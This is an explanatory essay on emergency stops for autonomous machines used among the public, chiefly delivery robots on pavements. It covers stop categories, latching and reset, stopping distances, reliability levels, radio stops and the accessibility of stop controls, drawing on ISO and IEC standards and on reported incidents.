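# Emergency stops that anyone can use on autonomous systems, and routes to a responsible controller

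## Two ways to let an endangered person stop a machine

An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine with one deliberate action, such as pushing a red button, to prevent or reduce harm. For decades, factories have placed these buttons within reach of the people who work the machines. Self-driving machines now also travel on pavements and roads, among people who have no training and often don't know who runs the machines.

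Suppose a delivery robot turns at a kerb, pins a woman's wheelchair against a lamp post and keeps pushing. Two passers-by run over to help. Neither owns the robot or ordered what it carries, and the employee who supervises it is in another city. Unless the robot has a stop control that strangers can find and use, or shows them how to reach that employee quickly, they can only try to pull it away.

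A two-part requirement would cover this case. Anyone at risk from the machine must be able to halt it, and where that is impractical, the machine must clearly direct them to a human who can. An *open-access stop* is an emergency stop that anyone present is able and permitted to use. The alternative is a *relayed stop*, which a controller carries out after someone at the scene asks for it. The *controller* is the person or staffed centre responsible for the system and able to halt it.

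A milder version of the invented pinned-wheelchair case happened in October 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a Starship Technologies robot idling in the kerb ramp she needed to leave the road. "It's terrifying because there is nothing I can do in the moment," she wrote on Twitter, as quoted in Government Technology's *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland Pa Sidewalks*. The university paused its tests of the robots, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship gave a different account of the danger and told The Spoon that its footage showed Ackerman getting onto the pavement. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reports that the tests resumed after the company changed its software.

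A stop button on that robot would not have helped Ackerman. By her account on the National Center on Disability and Journalism's site, the robot was already motionless when she reached it, and she needed it to move. In the case of the pinned wheelchair, a stop button would end the pushing but leave the robot where it is. A line to a controller who can drive the machine away can therefore give help that a stop button can't.

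### How close existing rules come

No code of practice appears to state both parts of the requirement explicitly. Japan's rules for delivery robots come nearest. Since April 2023, small remotely operated vehicles have been allowed on Japanese pavements under much the same rules as pedestrians, provided their users notify the authorities first. Each vehicle must have an emergency stop button that a person can easily operate from in front and from behind, in a colour that stands out from its surroundings, according to *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, a summary of the law from Japan's economy ministry, METI. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's public leaflet *令和５年４月１日から人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します* (2023) states that the vehicle must also display its notification number.

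So a Japanese robot has both the button and the number, whereas the two-part requirement would accept a route to a human in place of a button. The number is an official registration number, not a telephone number. *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023), a Kagoshima Prefectural Police circular on how officers should read the law, says the police want the operator's contact details in advance because the operator is not beside the robot. A passer-by can press the button herself, but she may well have to go through the police to reach the operator, which would be slow when someone in a wheelchair is stuck.

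### The terms in detail

An *autonomous system* is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a time without a human directing each one. Safety guidance from the University of York similarly defines it by its capability to take decisions free from direct human control. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous workplaces, uses a robot vacuum cleaner to distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic cleaner follows the same path around the room every time, while an autonomous one could decide not to clean at all, perhaps because someone in the house is asleep. People near an autonomous machine therefore can't reliably predict what it will do next from watching it for a minute.

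A *bystander* is a person near the system, or affected by it, who neither operates it nor has agreed to use it. The definition of the bystander's counterpart, the controller, deliberately combines two roles that different people often hold. Luckcuck and colleagues distinguish the operator, who gives a robot its instructions, from the responsible person, who is legally accountable for it (a term they take from the principles of robotics of the EPSRC, a British research council). An owner who is legally accountable for the robot but has no link to it cannot free anyone.

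Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, a "single human action" starts the stop function, which then overrides all the machine's other functions, as the legal scholar Oren Perez reports in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The function must also be available and operational at all times, according to a clause reproduced by IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches. The standard does not apply to hand-held or hand-operated machines, or to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also does not cover reversing, although designers may include it in the stop function, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *ISO 13850:2015*. A short reverse could matter more than the stop itself to someone pinned against a lamp post.

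A *protective stop* is a halt that the machine's own safety sensors trigger, without a human command. A robot makes a protective stop when it brakes because its cameras have detected a child. DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body, treats protective and emergency stops as separate measures in its guide to industrial robots.

The escalator button is a familiar example of an open-access stop. Perez uses it as his simplest case because the hazard is obvious, nobody needs permission to press the button, and stopping the steps is generally safe. An open-access stop is defined as one that anyone is both able and permitted to use, which excludes a button behind a locked panel or one marked for staff only.

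A relayed stop takes longer because someone has to contact the controller and explain the problem, but the controller may be able to do more than halt the machine. In Japan, under the Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024), a remote operator must be able to steer the robot and drive it forwards and backwards. A link that can only pause the robot does not count as remote operation. The operator could therefore back the robot off a trapped wheelchair.

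The last term is *safe state*, the condition in which a halted system poses the least danger. A system in its safe state may still be moving or powered. Researchers at the University of York give the example of a driverless car that must keep driving until it reaches the side of the road. A stationary vehicle that endangers nobody nearby can still cause harm elsewhere. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can hold up emergency vehicles, a kind of loss that existing safety terminology was not mainly written to cover. How a machine gets from motion to its safe state depends partly on its stop category, which specifies whether and when it loses power.

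### Why a stop supplements safe design

An emergency stop works only after someone has noticed the danger, reached the control and used it. The Tokyo police leaflet gives the top speed of a Japanese delivery robot as 6 kilometres an hour, or about 1.7 metres a second. If a bystander needs two seconds to understand what is happening and press the button, the robot travels more than three metres in that time. On a busy pavement, the nearest person is often closer than that, so the button will rarely prevent a collision. Low speed, light construction and protective stops have to do that, while the button limits what happens afterwards, such as pushing, dragging or a second impact. The person in most danger may also be the least able to press the button, because she is under the machine, is very young or cannot see where it is.

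Luckcuck and colleagues want software monitors that can force the robot into a safe state when it breaks its safety requirements, a remote-control link in case the autonomous software fails, and physical barriers in case the other safety systems fail too. They would let users and operators near the robot only after someone has demonstrated that it cannot harm them, even when it malfunctions. None of these measures depends on a stranger reacting quickly. Perez, from a legal perspective, similarly treats the stop as a fail-safe for when the ordinary safeguards have already failed. A manufacturer that relies on passers-by to press the button is giving part of the safety work to people who never agreed to do it.

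Even a robot with good sensors needs a stop button, because protective systems also fail, sometimes by misreading the people they are meant to protect. In September 2025 Mark Chaney-Gay, who has cerebral palsy, tried to overtake a Serve Robotics delivery robot on his mobility scooter in West Hollywood. The robot kept cutting into his path, then braked, and the two collided. Serve told CBS News (*West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision*, 2025) that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way had instead caused the robot to impede him. The robot then came to a full stop, which the company considers its "fail safe state". Chaney-Gay was not hurt, but he said he would have fallen if he had been on his crutches.

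A bystander could have seen that the robot was getting in the man's way while its software was still misjudging him. But probably nobody could have reached a button in those few seconds, and a sudden halt was part of what went wrong. The case is better evidence that protective systems need a backup than that a button would have been the right backup.

### What autonomy changes

In a conventional factory, the machine stays in one place and a trained operator stands beside it. She knows where the stop button is because she uses the machine every day. The person who sees a danger is usually the person with the authority and skill to stop the machine.

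When a robot is in the street, the person who controls it and the people within reach of it are different. The Shimane police define a place as remote if it is too far from the robot for someone there to stop it at once, which generally means more than a metre or two away. By that definition the controller is remote, and the only people close enough to stop the robot at once are strangers.

Autonomy also removes the human who was watching the robot. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reports that some delivery companies used to have a remote driver for the whole journey, but almost all of them now use robots that navigate by themselves, with human supervisors who step in only when necessary. A remote driver would probably have seen the wheelchair, whereas a supervisor may learn of it only when the robot's software or someone on the pavement raises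 an alarm. The article also cites a forecast by the research firm Transforma Insights that the number of automated urban delivery vehicles will grow from 28,000 in 2025 to 559,000 in 2035. Such forecasts are uncertain, but even a fraction of that growth would put many more strangers near these machines.

Those strangers may not know whom to call. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that councillors in Glendale, California, said delivery robots had appeared without warning and that they did not at first know which company was supplying them. A person trapped at a kerb is unlikely to know either.

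Safety standards have been slow to cover bystanders. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) examined the 2014 edition of EN ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, including machines that carry objects or patrol. They found that it lacked requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and that its guidance implicitly assumed the same hazards in public spaces as in homes and offices.

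### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice and that the red button is only its visible part. He asks four questions about any stop: what can be halted (technical affordances), who may halt it (interruption authority), on what evidence (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing).

Engineering determines what can be halted, where the halt takes effect, how fast, and with what risk of harm from the halt itself. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 of them for analysis. He found no stop in roughly 80 per cent. Where a stop had been possible but absent, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while cases involving vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical capacity.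 These proportions are rough, because it is hard for a language model or anyone else to judge from an incident report whether somebody could have stopped a system. They still suggest that the first job with physical machines is to fit a working control.

A person near a machine may still lack permission to stop it. In one of Perez's scenarios, a software agent controls a connected oven that overheats while a child is home alone. She has no account with the system, and the oven has no mechanical stop that anyone could use. In Philadelphia, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, halted an Uber Eats robot by standing in front of it. The police cited her for disorderly conduct when she refused to move, according to the Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. Her case shows that a person can have the power to stop a robot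 without clear permission, but it does not settle what someone in an emergency may do, because she was protesting and in no danger. In Japan, the law expressly authorizes police officers to stop or move a robot to prevent danger.

Danger is easy to prove when people can see it, as on an escalator or when a wheelchair is jammed against a post. In a chemical plant, nobody can see the pressure inside a vessel, so engineers write the shutdown thresholds into technical standards beforehand. Ackerman's case falls between the two, because a robot sitting still on a kerb ramp looks harmless to nearly everyone except a wheelchair user in the road with the lights about to change.

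That is why it matters whose judgement counts, and the two approaches differ most on this point. A bystander with an open-access stop can press it as soon as she thinks there is danger. With a relayed stop, she has to convince a controller who cannot see what she sees, or who sees it only through the robot's cameras. Starship checked Ackerman's account against its footage after the event, but a controller who takes a call from the kerb has to decide whether to believe the caller while the robot is still pushing.

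## From pressing the button to standstill

Suppose the robot that has pinned the wheelchair does have a red button, and a passer-by presses it. The button operates a switch, a circuit processes the signal, and other parts then cut the motor's power or brake the wheels. Engineers call this chain the emergency stop equipment. Its design also determines what happens when somebody later wants the robot to move again.

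Most of the rules for these steps come from ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of ISO 13850. It is still the current edition; ISO confirmed it in December 2020, and another periodic review began in October 2025. Where a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from this general one, the more specific standard takes precedence, so a future standard for pavement robots could tighten or relax any of these rules.

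### The button and its circuit

A single human action must start the stop, but several kinds of control can be used. The first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), listed mushroom-shaped push-buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and, for some applications, uncovered foot pedals as suitable controls. A phone app that requires the user to log in and then confirm doesn't qualify, even if its stop icon is prominent, because it takes too many actions.

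When someone presses an emergency stop button, rigid parts carry the push straight to the switch's contacts and force them apart. Engineers call this direct opening action, and the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) recommends it for electrical emergency stops. Many ordinary switches rely on a spring to separate their contacts, so a press may do nothing if the spring breaks or the contacts weld together. Pressing the emergency stop opens a circuit that normally carries current, so a cut wire has the same effect.

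The Commission's paper also rules out some devices that look or act like emergency stops. Small machines such as bench drills sometimes have a yellow flap with a red mushroom button on it, which covers the ordinary start and stop buttons. Pushing the flap pushes the stop button underneath. But a user can leave the flap open, and then there is no mushroom button to hit, so the device isn't available at all times. Light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners don't count either, because they trigger protective stops. By that reasoning, a robot maker cannot offer its obstacle sensors as a substitute for the button. (Height and visibility, which decide who can reach the button at all, are a separate matter.)

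ISO's rules give the emergency stop priority over all the machine's other functions except protective ones, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people, which it must leave intact. Some equipment therefore keeps its power during an emergency stop. A magnetic chuck, for example, would drop the workpiece it was gripping while the workpiece was still spinning if the power were cut.

On an autonomous machine, the stop has to keep that priority even when the software that runs the other functions has failed. A cheap design would connect the button to the navigation computer as one more input. But a frozen computer would never process the press, and one with faulty software may process it wrongly. People press the button when the machine is misbehaving, and often the computer will be the reason, so the stop would tend to fail when it was needed.

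An example with invented numbers shows how much a separate stop circuit matters. Suppose the navigation computer fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the stop circuit fails on one press in 10,000. If the two faults are independent, they coincide about once in 10 million hours. If the button works through the navigation computer and the same fault disables both, they fail together once in 1,000 hours.

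The usual remedy is a path from the button to the motor's power electronics that bypasses the navigation computer. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurance, describes a function called safe torque off, which cuts off the energy that could turn the motor. Even if the navigation computer keeps sending drive commands, the motor cannot drive the wheels. The path may still contain software. The handbook has a chapter on how engineers should specify, test and modify such software, which is realistic for a small program with one task but much harder for a whole navigation system.

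### Cutting the power or braking first

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), usually cited as IEC 60204-1, is a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's motors and other actuators. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes this as an uncontrolled stop. A category 1 stop is controlled, and the power stays on while the machine brakes and goes off once it has come to rest. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*.

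Only stop categories 0 and 1 qualify for an emergency stop. ISO set this rule in 1996, and a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL quotes the same rule from an earlier version of IEC 60204-1. That version bases the choice between the two categories on a risk assessment of the machine. Control Design classes emergency stops as category 1, which is too narrow.

The objection to category 2 is that the motor still has power. The electronics that hold it still could also turn it, so a person reaching under the machine would be relying on those electronics to work correctly. A robot should not stop this way with someone's foot under its wheel, but it reasonably can while waiting for a gap in the traffic, because it has to set off again in a moment.

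Category 0 is simpler, since no controller has to work for the power to go off. It can take longer to stop the machine, though, because a motor without power cannot brake, and the machine coasts unless a mechanical brake takes over. Category 1 can use the motor to slow the machine, but the drive electronics then have to keep working for a second or so after the press.

Hauke and colleagues describe two versions of the category 1 stop that limit this dependence. In one, a monitoring function checks that the machine is slowing as it should and removes the torque at standstill. The other removes the torque after a fixed time, whether or not the machine has slowed. The timer guarantees that the power goes off, but the delay can be too long. If the braking never starts and the timer runs for one second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels a metre and a half under full power before it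 begins to coast.

Whichever category the designer chooses, ISO requires hazardous movements to stop without creating new hazards and without further action by anyone. A crane that dropped its load when the power went off would not comply. The EU's Machinery Regulation also requires that loads on lifting machines cannot fall freely even if the power supply fails completely, so these machines need a brake or similar device that holds without power. If power-assisted steering loses its supply, the regulation requires the machine to stay steerable until it stops. Humanoid robots are harder to make safe because they fall over when their motors lose power.

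ISO also requires that a person deciding whether to press the button not have to consider the effects. This matters more in the street than in the factory, because a trained worker might know that a particular machine is better stopped at the top of its stroke, while a stranger at the kerb knows nothing about the robot's brakes or what it is carrying. If pressing the button could make things worse, the designer has to solve that problem in the machine.

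### How far the machine travels

The distance between the press and standstill has two parts. For a short time *t* after the press, the switch, circuit and brakes are still responding and the machine carries on at its speed *v*, covering *v·t*. It then slows at a rate *a*. Under constant deceleration it needs *v/a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v/2*, and so covers *v²/(2a)*. The stopping distance is therefore

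*d = v·t + v²/(2a)*

The values below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a pavement robot at a brisk walking pace and a car at about 40 kilometres an hour.

| Machine | *v* | *t* | *a* | Distance during delay | Distance while slowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement robot, braking | 1.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 0.45 m | 0.56 m | about 1.0 m |
| Same robot, coasting on the level | 1.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.3 m/s² | 0.45 m | 3.75 m | about 4.2 m |
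| Car, braking | 11 m/s | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 5.5 m | 10.1 m | about 15.6 m |

The middle row shows what can happen when a robot with no mechanical brake makes a category 0 stop. Going down a 5 per cent gradient, this robot would speed up after somebody pressed its emergency stop, because gravity would accelerate it at about 0.5 metres per second squared and friction would offset only 0.3 of that. A spring-loaded brake that closes when the power fails prevents this.

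Speed matters so much because it is squared in the second term. At 3 metres a second, the braking robot would need about 3.2 metres to stop, roughly three times as far as at 1.5 metres a second. A faster circuit makes less difference. At 1.5 metres a second, cutting the robot's delay from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds saves 30 centimetres.

None of these distances includes the bystander's reaction time. Allowing two seconds for it would bring the totals to about 4 metres for the braking robot and 38 metres for the car. An outside button on the car would be of little use at that speed, because nobody on the pavement could press it.

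Once the robot has pinned the woman against the lamp post, it is hardly moving, so its stopping distance is close to zero. The more important figure is how long the motor keeps pushing, which is about a third of a second with the assumed delay. But if a brake then locks the wheels, the robot may stay wedged against her with some of the pressure still on.

### Latching, release and restart

Most emergency stop buttons stay down after someone presses them. ISO requires the stop to stay in effect until a person deliberately resets it, and until then no start command may restart the movements it halted. Without this rule, an autonomous robot that still had a parcel to deliver could set off again as soon as the passer-by let go of the button.

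The 1996 edition of the ISO standard required that an emergency stop device be unable to latch without also generating the stop command, because a button that locked down without sending its signal would look as if it had stopped the machine. If the device broke, sending the stop command took priority over latching. A pull-rope, such as those that run along conveyor belts, had to trigger a stop automatically if it snapped or came loose.

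Somebody resets the stop by releasing the button, usually with a twist or pull. Under the 1996 rules, they had to do this by hand on the device itself, and the machine could not restart until someone had released every pressed button. For a pull-rope, ISO wanted the reset placed where a person could see the rope's whole length. Where that was impractical, it wanted the instructions to tell people to inspect the machinery along the rope and find out why someone had pulled it. Otherwise, a worker at one end of a long conveyor could clear a stop that a colleague at the other end still depended on.

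Releasing the button must not start the machine. The person releasing it is standing beside the machine, possibly in its path, so the restart has to be a separate command. In a factory, the same operator may well do both. On a pavement, a passer-by would release the button and the remote controller would restart the robot, which gives the controller a chance to check the cameras or ask whether everyone is clear.

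This division of labour makes it less serious if a stranger releases the button too early, because the robot stays where it is until the controller restarts it. Anyone who can press an open-access stop can probably also twist it out again, perhaps believing that a prankster pressed it. Safety then depends largely on whether the controller checks before restarting or clears stops routinely.

Latching can also delay a rescue, as in the pinned-wheelchair case. The controller could free the wheelchair user by reversing the robot, but that command has no effect while the button is down. A passer-by who pressed the button and then got through to the controller would have to release it before the robot could back away. To someone under stress, being told to undo the emergency stop may sound like the wrong advice.

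ISO allows the stop to include a reversing movement and requires that it not impair the release of trapped people. Hauke and colleagues give the example of an industrial guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. The knife and clamping bar must move back to free someone trapped in it, and springs supply the force. A pavement robot could instead have a brake that bystanders can release by hand, so that two people could roll it off a trapped person. On a hill, though, releasing the brake could let a heavy robot roll away.

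A latched button also does not make a machine safe to work on. ISO notes that an emergency stop is not a measure against unexpected start-up, a separate hazard with its own standard. Somebody who reaches into a wheel housing to free a trapped coat would be better protected by a switch that disconnects the battery. The European Commission mentions padlocking such switches so that nobody else can restore the power. Passers-by will rarely have such a switch or a padlock, so a person who is caught may have to wait for the operator's staff or a fire crew to free them.

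### Which machines one button halts

A large installation can have dozens of motors and many emergency stop buttons. The part that each button halts is its span of control. ISO's default is that every button halts the whole machine, but a span can also cover one section or a group of machines, and spans can overlap. ISO permits a narrower span where, for example, stopping all the linked machinery would create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. When setting the boundaries, designers have to consider the visible layout, whether people can recognise a danger from where they stand, and any hazards in adjacent areas.

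When a site has several spans, people must be able to tell at each button which machines it stops. The standard recommends showing this with a pictogram or the button's position, and advises against anything that requires reading or prior knowledge. This suits bystanders, who have had no training and may not read the local language.

The button on a single pavement robot would naturally be taken to stop the whole robot. Any arm or powered lid should stop too, because a passer-by won't know that a different computer drives the arm. It is less clear what the button should stop when two robots travel together. A person who presses the button on the leading robot may expect the follower to stop as well. If the follower keeps moving, it could hit the leading robot or the person who has just bent down beside it.

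A public button that halted the operator's whole fleet would be too broad, because one press would leave robots standing on crossings all over the city. The controller, however, may need a stop that broad, for instance when a faulty software update has reached every robot at once. How many robots a stop should halt therefore depends on who is pressing and how much of the danger that person can see.

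### How reliable the stop has to be

Engineers grade safety functions by performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of average probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is one that keeps the button from working. Hauke and colleagues give the ranges from the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The last column gives the equivalent average time between such failures for a machine that runs day and night.

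| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in 1 million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

To reach a given level, a design must have a low enough failure rate and also guard against software faults and against single causes that disable two channels at once, such as water in a shared housing.

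Designers find the level a function needs by asking three questions about the hazard: whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person could get out of the way. Serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of escape lead to level *e*. Hauke and colleagues specify that frequency does not depend on whether the same person is exposed each time. A pavement robot may pass any one pedestrian for only a few seconds, but it passes pedestrians all day, so its exposure counts as frequent. If it is heavy enough to injure someone seriously, the method points to level *d* if people could move away and level *e* if they could not, as is often the case for a wheelchair user boxed in at a kerb.

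It is less clear whether the method applies to emergency stops at all. Formally, the emergency stop is a complementary measure that backs up guards and sensors, and such measures have no required performance level. Hauke and colleagues argue that ISO 13849's requirements still apply, because people reach for the emergency stop when the other protection has failed or someone has defeated it, and because IEC 60204-1 requires control circuits to have an appropriate level of safety. Their argument seems right, and it is stronger for machines among the public, where nobody nearby can switch off the power at the wall.

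The calculation adds up the failure probabilities of every part in the chain, so the result depends on which parts the designer counts. In one of the handbook's examples, a large machine has 20 emergency stop buttons, each of which halts all 50 drives. Nobody can predict which button a person will press or where the person in danger will be, but no spot is within reach of all 50 drives. The designer therefore takes the worst location and counts one button, the logic and the drives that threaten a person there, which in the example are three. If each drive fails dangerously twice in 100 million hours (an invented figure), and the button and logic together add another two failures, the total is 8 in 100 million hours, within the range for level *e*. Counting all 50 drives would raise the total to just over 1 in a million hours and lower the stop to level *c*, even though the danger to people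 would be the same.

Even small failure probabilities add up across a large fleet. A thousand robots that each run 3,000 hours a year accumulate 3 million hours. At the weak end of level *c*, about nine of their stop buttons would fail each year, compared with roughly one every three years at the weak end of level *e*. A failed button hurts nobody until someone needs it, so finding the failure early matters a lot. A factory worker may discover a fault during an ordinary shift, but the button on a delivery robot might go unpressed for years. As early as 1996, ISO asked designers to consider periodic testing for stops that people seldom use.

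### When the stop signal travels by radio

A remote controller's stop command and the signal from an attendant's portable stop button both have to cross a radio link. The simplest design would transmit a message only when someone presses the button, but if the link is down, the message never arrives and the robot keeps moving. This design would not meet ISO's requirement that the stop be available at all times.

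In the safer design, the transmitter sends a short "all clear" message at regular intervals, and pressing the button ends or replaces it. If no "all clear" arrives within a set time, the machine stops itself. A lost link therefore stops the machine, much as a broken pull-rope stops a conveyor. IEC refers designers to a separate standard, IEC 62745, for the detailed requirements on cableless controls.

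A longer waiting time reduces false stops but delays real ones. Suppose the transmitter sends ten messages a second and 1 per cent of them go missing at random. A robot that stops after two missing messages in a row would make between three and four false stops an hour. If it waits for five, random losses would stop it only about once in 280,000 hours, but it may travel for an extra half-second before it reacts. Adding that half-second to *t* in the stopping-distance formula lengthens the pavement robot's stopping distance by 0.75 metres and the car's by 5.5 metres.

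On real links, message losses come in clusters. A robot that passes behind a lorry or under a bridge may lose every message for several seconds, which is longer than any reasonable waiting time. It will then halt wherever it is, possibly in the middle of a crossing. The designer can slow the robot as the signal weakens or keep it off routes with poor coverage, but a longer waiting time lets it travel further without a working stop.

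Portable buttons can also mislead people. A wireless stop that has lost its connection, or that belongs to another machine, looks the same as one that works, and somebody in a hurry will press whichever is nearest. The 1996 standard warned against confusing active and inactive controls, when the typical case was an unplugged handset for programming a robot. A button wired into the robot's body avoids this confusion and still works where there is no signal.

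## Where the control is placed and who can work it

A button wired into the robot's body works without a radio signal, but a stranger has to see it, recognise it as a stop, reach it, press it, and know that it worked. Any of these steps can fail on its own. A wheelchair user may see the button but be unable to reach it, and a blind person beside it may not know it exists.

### Colour, shape and height

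On most machines, the emergency stop is a red button on a yellow background, often with a mushroom-shaped head that a person can hit with her palm. *E-Stop*, a guide from the safety component maker Leuze, explains that people should recognise the device without having to think. The guide advises against printing text on it, but allows the emergency stop symbol in one place and rules it out in another.

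Most colour-blind people can make out the button because the yellow is much lighter than the red. A blind person could identify the button's mushroom head by touch, but she would first have to find it on a machine she has never handled. If every maker put the button in the same place, she could at least learn where to feel for it.

Leuze puts the button between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the surface people stand on. That range suits a standing adult, but other people can use only part of it. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, used an object one metre tall to represent a standing five-year-old in their safety tests. A child of that height could not reach a button at 1.7 metres. A low button can be hard for other people to use. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, worked with a woman who walks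 with a cane and wanted buttons she could press without stretching up or bending down, because either could throw her off balance.

A button about one metre up would probably suit most of these people, but some delivery robots are too small to have one there. Han and colleagues list Starship's robot as 55.4 by 56.9 by 67.8 centimetres, so even the top of its body is near the bottom of Leuze's range or below it. One wheelchair user told them she found short robots less user-friendly because she could at least touch the top of a taller one. Another participant thought large robots were more likely to block the pavement and frighten people. A short mast could raise the button without making the whole robot bigger, if it was sturdy enough for daily use.

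### Long machines

A production line fifty metres long needs more than one emergency stop button. According to Leuze, ISO 13850 sets no exact distance between buttons, but standards for particular machines do. On packaging machines, nobody should have to walk more than 5 metres to the nearest button, so the buttons can be up to 10 metres apart. A 2018 draft standard for conveyors allows up to 40 metres between buttons on straight lines longer than 80 metres, which could leave a person 20 metres from the nearest one. At a brisk walk of 1.5 metres a second, 5 metres takes about three seconds and 20 metres about thirteen.

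Pulling a cord anywhere along its length triggers the stop, so nobody has to walk to a button. Somebody whose sleeve has caught in a belt may be able to grab the cord beside her, whereas a button 20 metres away only helps if a colleague is closer to it. A blind worker can also find a cord more easily than a button, because it is within reach all along the machine.

### When the button moves with the machine

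A conveyor is fixed in place, so its designer knows where people will stand. A mobile robot carries its stop button with it, so anyone who wants to press the button has to move towards the hazard. Japan requires a button that people can easily operate from in front of the robot and from behind it. To press it while the robot is moving, a stranger has to stand in the robot's path or catch up with it from behind.

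A button on the side would avoid both, but she would have very little time to use it. Suppose she stands 30 centimetres from the line along which the button travels, her arm reaches 70 centimetres, and the robot passes at 1.5 metres a second. The button is within her reach for about 1.3 metres of its path, or less than 0.9 seconds. She would need about two seconds to understand what was happening and press it, so she would have to walk alongside the robot, which could hit her if it turned suddenly. The experts who tested a litter-collecting robot with Memmesheimer and colleagues noted that it sometimes turned so sharply that people had to get out of its way quickly.

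Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) decided against an on-board emergency button because they considered a physical button "counter-intuitive" on a mobile robot, although they thought an emergency switch was even more important in public than in a laboratory. Their paper, *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, describes two robotic rubbish bins that they ran in two New York plazas for a total of 20 hours in the summers of 2022 and 2023. Two hidden researchers steered the robots with small gamepads, while people in the plazas assumed that the robots were driving themselves.

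They used a *hold-to-run control*, which lets a machine move only while someone holds it. The motors stayed idle unless the operator held down a button on the gamepad, and releasing it stopped the robot right away. An operator who dropped the gamepad would therefore also stop the robot. (A startled person may grip harder instead, and a simple button can't tell the difference.)

The radio link was the weak point in early tests because a robot could go out of range just before the stop command arrived, and its motor controller would keep carrying out the last command it had received. The team added a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller that shuts down the motors if no signal arrives for one second. A robot moving at a brisk walking pace would still travel a metre and a half before the timer ran out.

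This arrangement gave the hidden operators a good way to stop the robots, but nobody else had one. A pedestrian who felt threatened had nothing to press and couldn't tell whom to ask, because the experiment depended on concealing the operators. When the team temporarily moved the robots to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, people complained that the robots put pedestrians at risk. A hold-to-run control also needs an attentive operator for every moving robot, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous fleet. Bu and colleagues give no reaction times or stopping distances, so their notes are better evidence of how an experienced team thought about the problem than of how well its solution protects people.

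The objection to an on-board button is strongest while the robot is moving freely. But when a robot has pinned a wheelchair against a lamp post, a passer-by can usually approach the robot from the side or behind, and a button on its body is the quickest control to reach.

### Touch, remotes, speech and gestures

Each alternative to a single button excludes different people. Most of the exclusions in this table are inferences from what each control requires a person to do, because researchers have rarely tested such stops with strangers.

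| Control | Who may be unable to use it | Problems in noise or crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons on several sides | Blind people who don't know where the buttons are; people who can't reach or press them | Noise doesn't matter, but a crowd can block the way |
| Touch-sensitive bumper | People who can't get close enough to touch it | Accidental knocks cause repeated stops |
| Handheld remote | Everyone except the person holding it | The holder may lose sight of the robot |
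| Voice command | People who can't speak, including some deaf people; small children; speakers of other languages | Noise drowns out the command, and a shout meant for someone else may stop the robot |
| Gesture | Blind people who can't tell where the cameras are; people with limited arm movement; children who don't know the sign | Other people block the cameras, and a wave to a friend may look like a command |

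A bumper requires the least knowledge, because it works even if the person has never noticed it. It triggers a protective stop rather than an emergency stop, although a bystander could also push it on purpose. The litter-collecting robot that Memmesheimer and colleagues tested had a camera and a bumper for detecting people, but only the bumper was part of a safety function. The camera detected most of the test objects but missed a thin chrome pipe that stood in for the leg of a charcoal grill.

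A bumper acts only after contact, so the robot must be slow and light enough not to hurt anyone it hits. The panel drove the robot into force-measuring devices at 0.3 metres a second, its target speed when driving itself. Under remote control it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. The robot may also set off again when the pressure ends, unless the maker designs the bumper's stop to latch. Pushing the bumper might free someone for a moment, but it wouldn't reliably keep the robot still while they got away.

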